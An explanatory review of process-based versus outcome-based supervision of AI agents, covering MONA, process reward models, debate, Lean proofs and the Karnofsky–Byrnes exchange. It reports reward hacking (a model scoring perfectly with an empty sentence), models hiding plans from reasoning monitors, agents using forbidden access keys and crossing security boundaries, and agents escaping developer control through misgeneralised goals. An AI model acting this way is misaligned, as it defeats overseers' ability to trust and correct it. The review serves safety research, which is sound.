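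Overseers benefit more clearly from help in finding faults. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented flaws. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise. The paper also describes tests of oversight in four games, including one about hidden backdoors in code. Debate was the most successful method for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system, but every method succeeded less often as that system grew stronger.

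AI judges matter because training needs far more judgments than people can supply. Evidence on whether debate helps them conflicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate can help a weak judge when it has to verify an answer it can see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that only the human judges benefited, in an experiment designed to exclude cases where a judge already knew the answer. An AI judge in the COVID-19 study may have already known some answers, because its training data could have included the claims.

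A judge can also check every fact correctly and still form the wrong impression. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that the way an AI presents true evidence can shape how people interpret it and affect their later judgments. For example, an overseer might confirm that the accelerator's magnets are strong enough and be so reassured that they never ask about radiation.

### When the answer key is wrong

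Chandra and colleagues show that experts can get answers wrong. Overseers could therefore still err if they judged the answer and ignored the method, as advocates of outcome rewards might suggest. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems with definite answers from physicists and graded AI agents on their final answers alone. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 correctly.

Astra's score was lower at first. When the experts rechecked the answers they had marked wrong, they found subtle errors in several of their own solutions. Once corrected, these solutions all agreed with Astra's.

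A training reward based on the original answers would have penalised correct work. DeepSeek's group comparison used 16 attempts at each question. If 15 attempts reached the right answer and one made the same mistake as the expert, grading against the expert's faulty solution would give the mistaken attempt an advantage of +3.87 and each correct one −0.26, so training would reinforce the mistake.

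Judging steps would not necessarily have been better, because an expert with a mistaken solution might have rejected a correct step that departed from it. Yet the experts recognised their errors when they re-examined their solutions, which supports the hope that people can judge better work than they can produce. They knew which solutions to re-examine because Astra's answers differed from theirs, so if Astra had made the same mistake as an expert, nobody would have looked again.

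Faulty answer keys are common. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed six sets of test problems. In the three sets drawn from public sources, they examined 152 questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. The model was at fault in only four, and the other 148 had a faulty question, reference answer or grader. One grader rejected a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is equal. In a separate set of 50 condensed matter problems, the experts had to repair 29 and discard one.

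Outcome rewards also depend on the overseer's competence, even in a field where results are unusually clear, because somebody has to work out the correct answer before anyone can quickly check attempts against it. But a developer can correct an answer key once and use it for every later attempt, while an overseer who judges steps has to understand each new method the agent tries.

### Proofs that nobody has to follow

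Formal mathematics lets people accept an argument they can't follow, because software can check the proof line by line. When OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, it released a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, alongside the readable one, as *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) notes.

Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics that arises because no researcher can personally verify every result. People used Lean this way before AI wrote the proofs. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a set of slides by Lean's creator, describes how a team led by Johan Commelin used it to check a proof that Peter Scholze had written but still had small doubts about. The team verified and even simplified the proof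 without fully understanding it.

This is a real counterexample to the claim that an overseer must understand a method before trusting what it produces. With a proof, the overseer can leave the steps to a machine and judge what they establish. That still takes care. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers:

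aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all 0. Lean accepts it as well-formed but rejects any proof of it. A mistaken statement can also be true and provable, which is more dangerous because the proof then passes. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code did so, but a reader who saw only that it passed might have assumed it did.

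Checking the statement alone can be a large job. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, but a person would only have to check the definitions, which take up about 5,600 of those lines, to know what the theorem means. Even so, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully.

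Lean is also of limited help with Christiano's accelerator. It could be used to verify a calculation in the design, but nobody has formally stated what it means for the machine to work and harm no one. A valid proof also doesn't establish that the agent that wrote it behaved well. Xena's author isolated Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from the rest of the computer before compiling it, because AI-written code could in theory delete files.

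A developer could use Lean to reward individual steps by checking each intermediate result. Lean would reliably show whether a step is valid, but a valid step may not help complete the proof, and MONA's approval also has to reflect how useful the step will be. Human understanding helps predict that usefulness. Computational Complexity's *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026) notes that a proof can show why a theorem is true, which a checker's verdict alone does not.

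### Where the means are easier to judge

People can judge results more easily than means when they can state the goal exactly and test it with little effort. Means are easier to judge when results arrive late or when a fault is visible in the action itself.

| Task | Judging the result | Judging the means |
|---|---|---|
| Playing Go | The rules settle it | Experts can mistake a brilliant move for a blunder |
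| Proving a theorem in Lean | A program checks it, once people have checked the statement | A person may be unable to follow the proof |
| Calculating a physical quantity | Quick if the answer key is right | An expert may have to redo the calculation |
| Forecasting a vaccine's effects over thirty years | Takes thirty years | Reviewers can check the evidence and reasoning now |
| Emailing a supplier | A discount looks the same however the agent won it | A reader who knows the facts can see that the email is misleading |
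| Designing a particle accelerator | Slow, expensive and incomplete | The argument may be beyond any reader |

A single project can need both kinds of judgment. Chandra and colleagues note that a physicist reaches a calculation with a checkable answer only late in the work, after choosing a theory and a question worth asking. Physicists broadly share a sense of which questions are interesting, though they are far from a consensus. Chandra and colleagues report that, in their experience, current agents lack this taste. An overseer could judge an agent's choice of question today, then check the answer to the calculation that follows.

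*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of methods for overseeing agents, finds that step supervision does well in mathematics when individual steps have answers that can be checked, but that open-ended work by agents often has no such answers. Mathematical problems usually have checkable results too, so the best evidence for step supervision comes from the area where it is least needed. According to the review, it is too early to rank step supervision against debate and other methods for agents in real use.

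In open-ended work, overseers may be better at recognising forbidden steps than the best one. A reviewer who could not design an accelerator can still object when an agent deletes a failing test, invents a measurement or lies to a supplier. Smaller steps make such acts easier to spot, but they don't help when the harm comes from a choice that only someone who understood the physics would question.

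## Whether steps that look good are good

Even an overseer who understands the subject can only rate a step by how it looks. If the overseer approves sound steps 80% of the time and polished but unsound ones 85% of the time, training on approval will favour the unsound ones. An overseer who judges an untrained agent's work well can still make this mistake, because that work may rarely be both polished and wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for plausible-looking steps may learn to "sound correct while becoming less reliable".

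Some ways of looking good are familiar. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, list flattery, wordiness and neat formatting.

### A perfect score for an empty sentence

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on problems from a hard American mathematics competition. Its only reward came from a process reward model, and they ran the experiment with two such scorers. The Skywork scorer estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the reward was the last step's score. The Qwen scorer looks for the first mistake, and the reward was the lowest score of any step.

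With the Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The empty sentence contains no mistake, so the scorer did not mark it down. Using the lowest step score as the reward made the problem worse, because an extra step could never raise the reward. An honest attempt whose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 gets a reward of 0.4, while the empty sentence gets 1.0.

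The problems were probably too hard for such a small model, so it had few ways to increase its reward except by making its work look better. But developers have the most reason to want step scores on problems this hard, since an outcome reward provides no training signal when every attempt fails. A shorter horizon would not have helped, because the model receives no response from its environment until it finishes writing, which makes the whole solution one step under MONA's definition.

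### Diligence that never finishes

An agent can also take too many good steps. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a language model to edit film trailers. In one of four tasks, it chose shots from a film, and its final score depended on how well they matched the shots in the released trailer. A separate model also scored every turn after seeing the results of that turn's tool calls. These turn scores had half the weight of the final score in training. Each one reinforced only its own turn, so this part of the reward had a horizon as short as MONA's.

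The turn scores encouraged the agent to look at more footage and reason for longer, which seems to have helped at first. But after 30 of the 50 training updates, the turn scores kept rising while the final scores fell. The agent kept gathering evidence and often ran out of budget before delivering anything. In another run, the researchers phased out the turn scores between updates 20 and 30.

| Training signal | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off by a budget limit | Average final score |
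|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 52 | 0.3% | 0.413 |
| Final score plus turn scores throughout | 166 | 44.1% | 0.334 |
| Final score plus turn scores, phased out | 100 | 6.2% | 0.447 |

Checking the footage again isn't dishonest, and someone rating one turn at a time has little reason to object to it. The kind of overseer MONA calls for should mark down a check that leaves too little time to finish the task, but would need to know how much time and work are left.

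The turn scores were still useful. On the longest task, which involved sound and transitions, they raised the average from 0.201 to 0.239 when kept throughout training and to 0.293 when phased out. Phasing them out worked best overall, but later training then relies on the outcome reward alone. That suits trailers, where the final score is a reasonable measure of success, but it would not suit a task where developers turned to step scores because they distrusted the outcome measure.

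### How bad is an oversold step?

Byrnes says that audits train an agent to propose steps that look better than they are. Karnofsky's defence of step supervision does not depend on preventing this. Byrnes reports him as replying that overselling a step is not the sort of tendency that ends with AI out of human control. Byrnes is inclined to agree.

Byrnes expects the agent's explanations to become more elaborate as training continues. They may turn into subtle manipulation, and into outright disinformation where the auditors can't check the facts. He still considers this much less bad than manipulating the auditors into helping the AI escape. In the lidar project, the agent is rewarded for overselling a mediocre email, whereas training on results could reward it for secretly pressuring a supplier.

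The reply is about losing control of AI, but a step that looks better than it is can do serious harm even if people keep control. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved more faulty programs after the model had trained on human approval. A faulty program in a medical device could kill someone even if the AI that wrote it never did anything covert.

Overselling may also lead to worse behaviour. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on apparently harmless shortcuts can go on to deceive people and conceal their intentions. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that, on difficult tasks, use access keys they shouldn't or cross security boundaries. It speculates that such behaviour reflects a general "apparent-success-seeking", a tendency to try to appear to have done well. If one tendency produces both overselling and covert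 action, rewarding overselling could make covert action more likely. Current models learn from many kinds of reward, though, so their behaviour doesn't show whether approval alone would have this effect.

### The thinking behind each step

An auditor of the lidar project sees a series of sensible proposals, such as listing the existing types of lidar and then searching the patents. The series looks like a process, but each proposal is itself the outcome of thinking that nobody has supervised. For this reason, Byrnes writes in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* that the label "process-based" is "almost a shell game". The developers plan to audit the proposals but, in his terms, only hope that nothing more dangerous happens between them.

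Rewarding good proposals reinforces whatever thinking produces them. Byrnes argues that this thinking includes planning ahead, pursuing subgoals and inventing strategies that no person would use. It also includes predicting how the auditor will react to different proposals, which lets the agent choose the one that scores best. An agent trained this way would have many of the skills needed to make a proposal the first step in a harmful long-term plan, if its goals ever favored one.

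A short optimisation horizon does not rule out such plans, since Ngo and Shah agree that short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted thinking. If an agent best predicts an email's rating by working out the email's consequences itself, training will reinforce long-term thinking. Ngo adds that nobody has specified precisely what short-sighted thinking would mean in a machine, and Shah does not count such thinking among the main benefits of short-sighted training.

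Byrnes expects an agent that thinks about the future to come to care about it. Suppose the agent cares partly about its next rating and partly about making lidar cheap. In 99 audits out of 100, the proposal that does more to make lidar cheap also gets the better rating, so training reinforces both motives. In the remaining audit the two motives conflict, and training favours the motive to get a good rating.

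These corrections work only for conflicts that arise in training. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent might have a chance to escape its developers' control and pursue cheap lidar without them. If it took that chance, the next correction would come too late. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that fits its training but causes unwanted behaviour in new situations.

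Karnofsky accepts that this could happen, but in a comment that Byrnes quotes, he calls it "noticeably less likely" under process-based supervision than trouble from reinforcing the pursuit of unintended outcomes. An agent trained under his rule might plan as well as one trained on outcomes, but it would never have learned from real-world success that covert action works. Karnofsky gives significant weight to the possibility that misgeneralised goals would not be a problem under such training.

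Byrnes doubts that this is enough. He agrees that the rule should stop training from gradually encouraging an agent to seek power, but he still regards misgeneralised goals as a "massive problem". He would share most of Karnofsky's optimism about an AI that learned almost entirely by imitating human text, because it would make only the kinds of plans people typically make, which don't include coups against humanity. That optimism is less justified if training rewards long stretches of private thinking, because the agent can then learn ways of thinking that people don't use. Byrnes would rather intervene directly on an AI's motives, and he doesn't see how auditing its proposals makes that easier.

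The two positions are largely compatible. Karnofsky compares the rule with training on outcomes, while Byrnes wants a strong reason to believe that an AI won't want to kill him. The rule could reduce the risk considerably and still leave more than Byrnes would accept. He also assumes that advanced AI will learn more like a human brain than like today's language models, and says that readers who expect otherwise may reach a different conclusion.

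The danger depends on how much the agent thinks between proposals. Byrnes worries far more about an agent that thinks for an hour with a large scratchpad and a saved copy of the internet than about one that makes a single pass through a language model. If the agent does very little hidden thinking, he no longer worries about sudden betrayal, but he doubts that it could do much useful work.

### Leaving written reasoning unrewarded

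If unsupervised thinking is the problem, a developer might try supervising it. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so an overseer could reward the reasoning as well as the action. Some researchers hold that developers should never do this, because a model that loses reward for revealing a bad plan can learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning and carry it out anyway. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges in its review of earlier work that models may "obfuscate or game the monitor itself".

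This is a safety argument against rewarding means only when the means are written thoughts, so a developer can still reward actions. Under Karnofsky's rule, the auditor rates the proposed email without reading the thinking behind it. The rating still changes how the agent thinks, but the reward doesn't depend on how those thoughts would look to a reader. MONA's programming experiment likewise rewarded the tests the agent wrote, which were part of its work.

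The conflict is sharper for process reward models and for Ought's approach, because both supervise steps of reasoning. A mathematical solution may be both a product for readers and the model's own working. A developer could separate the two by letting the model work in an unrewarded scratchpad and then submit a solution for scoring. Reviewers could use the submitted steps to check whether the argument holds, but not to learn how the model found it. Similarly, if an explanation attached to a proposal helps to win approval, auditors should treat it as part of the agent's case and look elsewhere for evidence of the agent's intentions.

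### Telling better work from better presentation

A rising approval score can mean that the agent's work has improved or only that it looks better. To find out which, developers need a measure that responds to only one of these. In mathematics, they can use the share of correct answers. For other work, they can change the presentation and check whether the score drops.

Tiwari and colleagues did this by rewording solutions without changing their mathematical content. On problems held back from training, the original model's solutions averaged 0.246 on the Skywork scorer, and the trained model's averaged 0.641. Rewording the trained model's solutions lowered their average to 0.472, so 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on wording. Much of the other 57% may have come from elaborate working that was wrong however it was worded, rather than from better reasoning, because the model still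 got almost nothing right on its training problems.

Another check is to use a scorer that played no part in training. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) compared a model trained on step scores alone with one trained by its own method, which rewards right answers and uses step scores only when every attempt at a problem fails. It scored both models' work with the Qwen scorer used in training and with a different one, Math-Shepherd.

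| Training method | Scorer used in training | Independent scorer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step scores alone | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The model with the higher training score did much worse with the independent scorer, which suggests that it had learned to produce what one scorer rates highly. The test is weaker evidence that VeriGate improved reasoning, because both models were almost always wrong. Two scorers can also miss the same errors, as can two human experts with the same training.

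Developers can test whether a search agent uses what it finds by altering the evidence. Ma and colleagues found that agents rewarded for the format of their searches and the correctness of their answers may search without using the results. In their method, the agent must say whether the documents it retrieved were helpful and cite the ones it relied on. The method then degrades a document the agent called helpful and measures how far the agent's probability of calling it helpful falls. If it drops from 0.9 to 0.2, the agent earns a reward of 0.7. If it stays at 0.9, the agent earns nothing, because its verdict didn't depend on the document. The nationality swap in the loan experiment used similar logic. But Ma and colleagues make their test part of the reward, which makes it less trustworthy than a test kept out of training, because an agent could learn to react to damaged documents without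 relying on sound ones.

When the overseers are human, a developer could send a random sample of approved and rejected steps to reviewers who have far more time and no role in training. Suppose the overseers' approval rate rises from 60% to 80% during training, while the reviewers approve 55% of steps at the start and 56% at the end. The agent has then mostly learned to please its overseers. If both rates rise by about 20 points, its work has probably improved.

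None of these tests would expose the agent Byrnes worries about, whose steps really are good for as long as good steps serve its goals. Ngo suggests treating it as a warning sign if a plan changes greatly when the supervisor starts paying closer attention. Developers can also stage opportunities to misbehave and see whether the agent takes them. Byrnes points out that punishing an agent caught this way might teach it to dislike harmful plans, or only to dislike getting caught. The agent could pass later tests in either case, so developers would need some way to examine its motives directly to tell which lesson it had learned.

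## How much capability is lost

Safety researchers call the performance given up for a safety property its capability cost, or alignment tax. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes defines this by imagining two teams, one that has to use step supervision and another that may do whatever makes its AI most powerful. The capability cost is how much more powerful the second team's AI is.

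An agent can score lower in training without being less capable. In the Camera Dropbox example, an agent that gives up the hack loses half its measured reward but does its job better. Measuring how much capability is lost therefore requires a score that the agent hasn't learned to game. Most published comparisons use the share of math problems answered correctly, which is close to true performance but doesn't reflect how the model reached its answers.

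### Right answers with wrong working

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of step and outcome supervision on a language task, using school word problems. The step-supervised model learned to imitate full solutions written by people. The outcome-supervised model saw five worked examples, made 96 attempts at each problem and trained on the attempts that reached the right answer. Imitation required hundreds of words or word fragments of human writing per question, while outcome training required one to four, enough to state the answer.

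In testing, each model wrote 96 solutions and gave the most common answer. In some versions, a separate scoring model weighted the vote. People then checked a sample of the solutions with correct answers for mistaken steps.

| How the solver learned | What weighted the vote | Wrong answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| From its own right answers | Nothing | 23.5% | 19.8% |
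| From human solutions | Nothing | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From its own right answers | Outcome-trained scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From human solutions | Outcome-trained scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From human solutions | Step-trained scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced nearly the same share of wrong answers, but outcome training left more flawed reasoning. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. The outcome-trained model found that he uses six a day, then wrote that there are two days in a day and multiplied to get 12. Training on final answers rewards this solution as much as a sound one. The reasoning figures are noisy because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% could be as low as 7.9% or as high as 31.7%, depending on whether a mistake counts when only one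 rater saw it.

The outcome-trained scorer learned only from whether final answers were right, yet its ratings matched human judgments of the steps 85% of the time and the outcome labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a bad step may be less likely to make the result wrong.

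The study also gives a rough measure of how much capability is lost with a short horizon. In one version, the solver generated 96 candidates for each step, and training reinforced the one that the step-trained scorer rated highest. When this solver wrote a single solution to each test problem, it got 34.4% wrong, compared with 31.2% for a solver trained on whole solutions chosen by the outcome-trained scorer. When a simple vote among 96 solutions decided each answer, the two solvers did equally well. The three-point gap may partly reflect the amount of data, because the step-trained scorer learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions, while the outcome-trained scorer learned from up to 96 attempts at each of about 7,000 problems.

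### Picking the best of many solutions

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more labels. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. One scorer learned from these labels to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and it multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution. If nine steps get 0.99 and one gets 0.3, the solution scores 0.99⁹ × 0.3, or about 0.27, so a single bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. Another scorer learned only from whether final answers were right.

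Each scorer then picked one solution per test problem from as many as 1,860. The step-trained scorer's picks were right 78.2% of the time. It beat the outcome-trained scorer however many solutions there were to choose from, and its lead widened as the number grew. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the step-trained scorer was right on 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained scorer and 61.3% for a majority vote.

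The two scorers had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test with small models. They used the large step-trained scorer in place of human labellers and trained the small scorers on the same solutions with different kinds of label. The scorers trained on step labels still did clearly better. Lightman and colleagues' explanation is that most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so marking the whole solution wrong reveals little, while a step label shows where the mistake is. They think Uesato and colleagues found no such advantage in final answers because that study used too few step labels.

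Lightman and colleagues concluded that step supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. Their experiment supports the performance claim, at least in mathematics. But it graded the chosen solutions only on their final answers and, like the earlier study, gave the models no opportunity to deceive anyone or tamper with their scores.

It also used the scorers only to choose among solutions, not to train the solver, so the solver could not learn what the scorers overrate. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on step scores alone, it learned to write one empty sentence that received the maximum score.

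The people labelling steps had help that an overseer would usually lack. OpenAI's labellers could see the correct final answer, and those in the earlier study could see a complete reference solution. Most of the solutions OpenAI's labellers saw ended in a wrong answer, so they could tell there was a mistake to find. An overseer judging a step in a thirty-year forecast has no correct answer to consult.

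### Why DeepSeek gave up on step scores

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on *DeepSeek-R1* and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists DeepSeek's reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step or to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a learned model as the judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the judge in response complicates the whole process.

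Steps become harder to judge as models learn to check their own work. Uesato and colleagues asked raters to mark the first major mistake, meaning a step that was wrong or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer, and then labelled that step and every later one as incorrect. OpenAI's labels also stopped at the first mistake. Under either rule, a solver that makes a mistake and then fixes it gets no credit for the fix. DeepSeek's model improved largely by writing out this kind of self-correction, which training on these labels could have discouraged.

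Reward hacking affects learned judges in general, including those that rate finished answers. DeepSeek found that a model trained on a learned measure of helpfulness could earn high ratings while getting worse at complex reasoning. A program that compares an answer with an answer key is much harder to exploit, but this favours outcome rewards only for tasks where such a program exists.

Training on checkable answers has since spread widely, and Agrawal and colleagues call it a "core driver of progress" in reasoning models.

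### Using step scores when every attempt fails

Outcome training also limits capability on hard problems. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem and makes 16 attempts, all 16 will fail about 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85). DeepSeek's method compares attempts with one another, so when they all fail, the model learns nothing from them. Agrawal and colleagues found that a small model earned no reward on 45.6% of the problems in a standard training set and 82.9% of those in a harder one. After one pass of outcome training, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

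Their method, VeriGate, turns to step scores only for these problems. The table averages the accuracies they report on six mathematics tests.

| Training signal | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Step scores only | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| Right answers, with step scores when every attempt fails | 27.8% | 43.6% |

Agrawal and colleagues report an improvement over rewarding right answers alone of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger. Those figures average the relative gains on each test, so a tiny change on a hard test can move the average a lot. On one competition of 30 problems, the larger model went from two right answers to three, which counts as a 50% gain. In percentage points, the average gains are about 3 for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger.

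Some of the benefit may be possible without step scores. Another method that rewards only right answers brought the smaller model to 26.6%, more than halfway to VeriGate's result.

VeriGate is also not a safety method in the way MONA is. Whenever some attempts succeed and others fail, it is ordinary outcome training. When it uses step scores, it credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, so a step can earn reward by leading to later steps that score well. A version that credited each step only with its own score averaged 25.3% with the smaller model, compared with 27.8% for the full method. This is another hint that a shorter horizon lowers performance by a few points, although differences this small on short tests may be partly luck.

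The film-trailer experiment described in the previous section had a similar result, with step scores helping most when the researchers phased them out in favor of the final score. In both cases, the developers trusted the outcome measure and used step scores to help the agent do well on it. The results provide little evidence about tasks where a developer distrusts the outcome measure.

### Whether outcome training needs more data

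Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a single score for a whole attempt is nearly as useful as a score for every step, even though the single score seems to contain much less information.

Suppose a task has two steps, and every route passes through the same halfway point. The agent chooses A or B before that point and C or D after it. A learner sees only the totals, which are 0.9 for A then C, 0.6 for A then D, and 0.5 for B then C. Choosing D over C loses 0.3, so the learner can work out that B then D is worth 0.2 without ever seeing it. With ten such steps there are 1,024 routes, but eleven well-chosen totals are enough to work out the rest.

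The general method searches for step rewards whose sums best match the observed totals, then hands them to any algorithm designed for step rewards. For a given way of acting, the error in its estimated total reward is at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts in the data, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Halving the error takes four times as many attempts, and doubling the number of steps may take eight times as many.

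C measures how well the data covers the behaviour of interest. It is the largest ratio of how often that behaviour takes an action in a situation to how often the data includes that action there. If each action in the data is chosen at random from two options, the ratio in the ten-step example is 2. Jia and colleagues show that covering the individual steps is enough. Researchers had expected to need coverage of whole routes, for which the ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Jia and colleagues conclude that if step supervision does better in practice, the likely reason is a weakness in current outcome-training algorithms rather than a shortage of information.

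The proof assumes that someone has already collected data covering the relevant actions, and that the true reward function is among the candidates. It also relies on different sequences of actions leading to the same situation. For a language model that writes one word at a time, the situation is usually everything written so far, so two attempts that differ in one word never reach the same situation afterward. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering the individual steps with data is then no easier than covering whole attempts. The theorem therefore guarantees much less for language models than its headline result suggests.

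The gap between step rewards and outcome rewards can also be much larger when a learner has to gather its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that outcome rewards are often enough in this setting too, but it constructs a two-step task where they are not. The reward depends on d numbers that the learner must discover. With step rewards, the number of attempts needed grows roughly with d², so doubling d quadruples it. The number grows exponentially when the learner sees only the total reward, so doubling d squares it.

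Both papers treat the outcome as the sum of the true step rewards. This leaves out the case that matters most for safety, in which an overseer objects to something that never affects the total. In the mask problem, for example, the claim that there are two days in a day did not lower the score. No amount of outcome data will teach a model to avoid such a step.

Developers can also compute step scores from outcomes, but the choice of formula matters. Suppose a solver has a 90% chance of success and writes five lines of padding that don't change it. If training adds up the chance of success after each step, the padding earns 4.5. If it rewards each step for how much it raises that chance, the padding earns nothing. Jia and colleagues prove that the second method preserves the best policy, while the first can favour a worse one.

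### The learned approver in Camera Dropbox

The mathematics experiments did not measure how much capability is lost by preventing a known hack. Heath's March 2026 study of a learned overseer in Camera Dropbox came closer to measuring this. Its best run never hacked but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval.

Most of that gap probably comes from the shorter training, since the original runs lasted roughly 650 times as long. If a training step means one move on the grid, as it usually does in such software, the agent's 1,536 steps allowed only about 30 full-length attempts. Its average true score was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 that an agent gets for wandering until time runs out. Heath also attributes the result to too little training.

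The absence of hacking is also weak evidence, because an agent under ordinary training might not have found the hack in so few steps either.

In the best run, the overseer's two simple models also learned from only 512 examples, and Heath warns that their approval may have been too weak to teach the agent anything, good or bad. Most settings were run only once. To separate the capability lost to a learned overseer from that lost to brief training, researchers would need to train agents under exact and learned approval for the same number of steps, until at least one of them mastered the task.

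### Could the cost be unlimited?

Byrnes expects the loss of capability in very advanced AI to be "potentially infinite", because an agent trained this way might be unable to do anything significant. He compares it to an employee who believes that the world will end as she presses Send on each email, and that her boss will then judge her on that email alone. She cares about the future only as far as her boss would consider it, whereas even a lazy employee cares a little about next week's meeting.

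One of Byrnes's reasons is that the auditor hasn't been doing the work. Suppose an agent designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This may be an excellent question, but the auditor would have to pick it out from a thousand or a million similar proposals. If one proposal in 1,000 is useful and the auditor wrongly approves 1% of the others, only about one in eleven approved proposals will be useful. Byrnes thinks an audit good enough to avoid this might take nearly as long as redoing the project.

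Rewarding approval may also make agents worse at finding out what they need to know. In the lidar project, the agent might say that it is unsure about the laser safety rules and propose buying the standard for $225. The auditor can't tell whether the agent is really unsure. Approval therefore rewards questions that the auditor thinks would help, which may not be the ones that would clear up the agent's confusion. Byrnes adds that the agent would miss good moves that no auditor can understand, such as AlphaGo's move 37.

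Byrnes offers these as arguments about future systems, not as measurements. He says today's AI might lose no capability, or even gain some, and he worries that his complaints have good answers he did not look hard enough for.

Sampling answers part of the first complaint. Under Karnofsky's rule, auditors check only a small random share of steps, so they can spend a long time on each one. If they check one step in 1,000 and spend 100 times as long on it as the agent did, auditing adds only 10% to the total work. They could also follow the project from the start. But fewer audits mean fewer training signals, and more time doesn't give auditors the knowledge the agent already has.

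### Work that no program can score

How much capability is lost also depends on what the unrestricted team could do instead. Byrnes assumes that this team can train on something better than approval. Ought's case for step supervision is based on tasks where the team can't, because the results arrive decades later or nobody can measure them. On such tasks, step supervision could be the best method available even if it is slow and limited.

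Recent evidence suggests that current training leaves a gap in AI's ability to do open-ended tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. When they first tested whether leading agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

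Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The article, which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

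This shows where outcome training is weak, but not that step supervision would do better. People can still judge the results of some open-ended work. The reviewers who rejected the agents' papers judged finished products, and a developer could train on such verdicts. But experts review papers much more slowly than a program checks answers, and reading every step of the research would take them even longer.

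Developers would therefore want AI overseers to do most of the judging. But METR also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. If models are poor judges of open-ended reasoning, step supervision will be hardest to scale on the tasks where outcome rewards are least useful.

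## A sacrifice of performance or a different goal

In the loan experiment, the agent trained with MONA averaged about 0.4 points per decision, while an agent that used the applicant's nationality could average 1. The MONA agent is worse at the job if the lender wanted as many correct decisions as possible. But if the lender wanted the best decisions possible without using nationality, the MONA agent did the job perfectly and the other agent failed.

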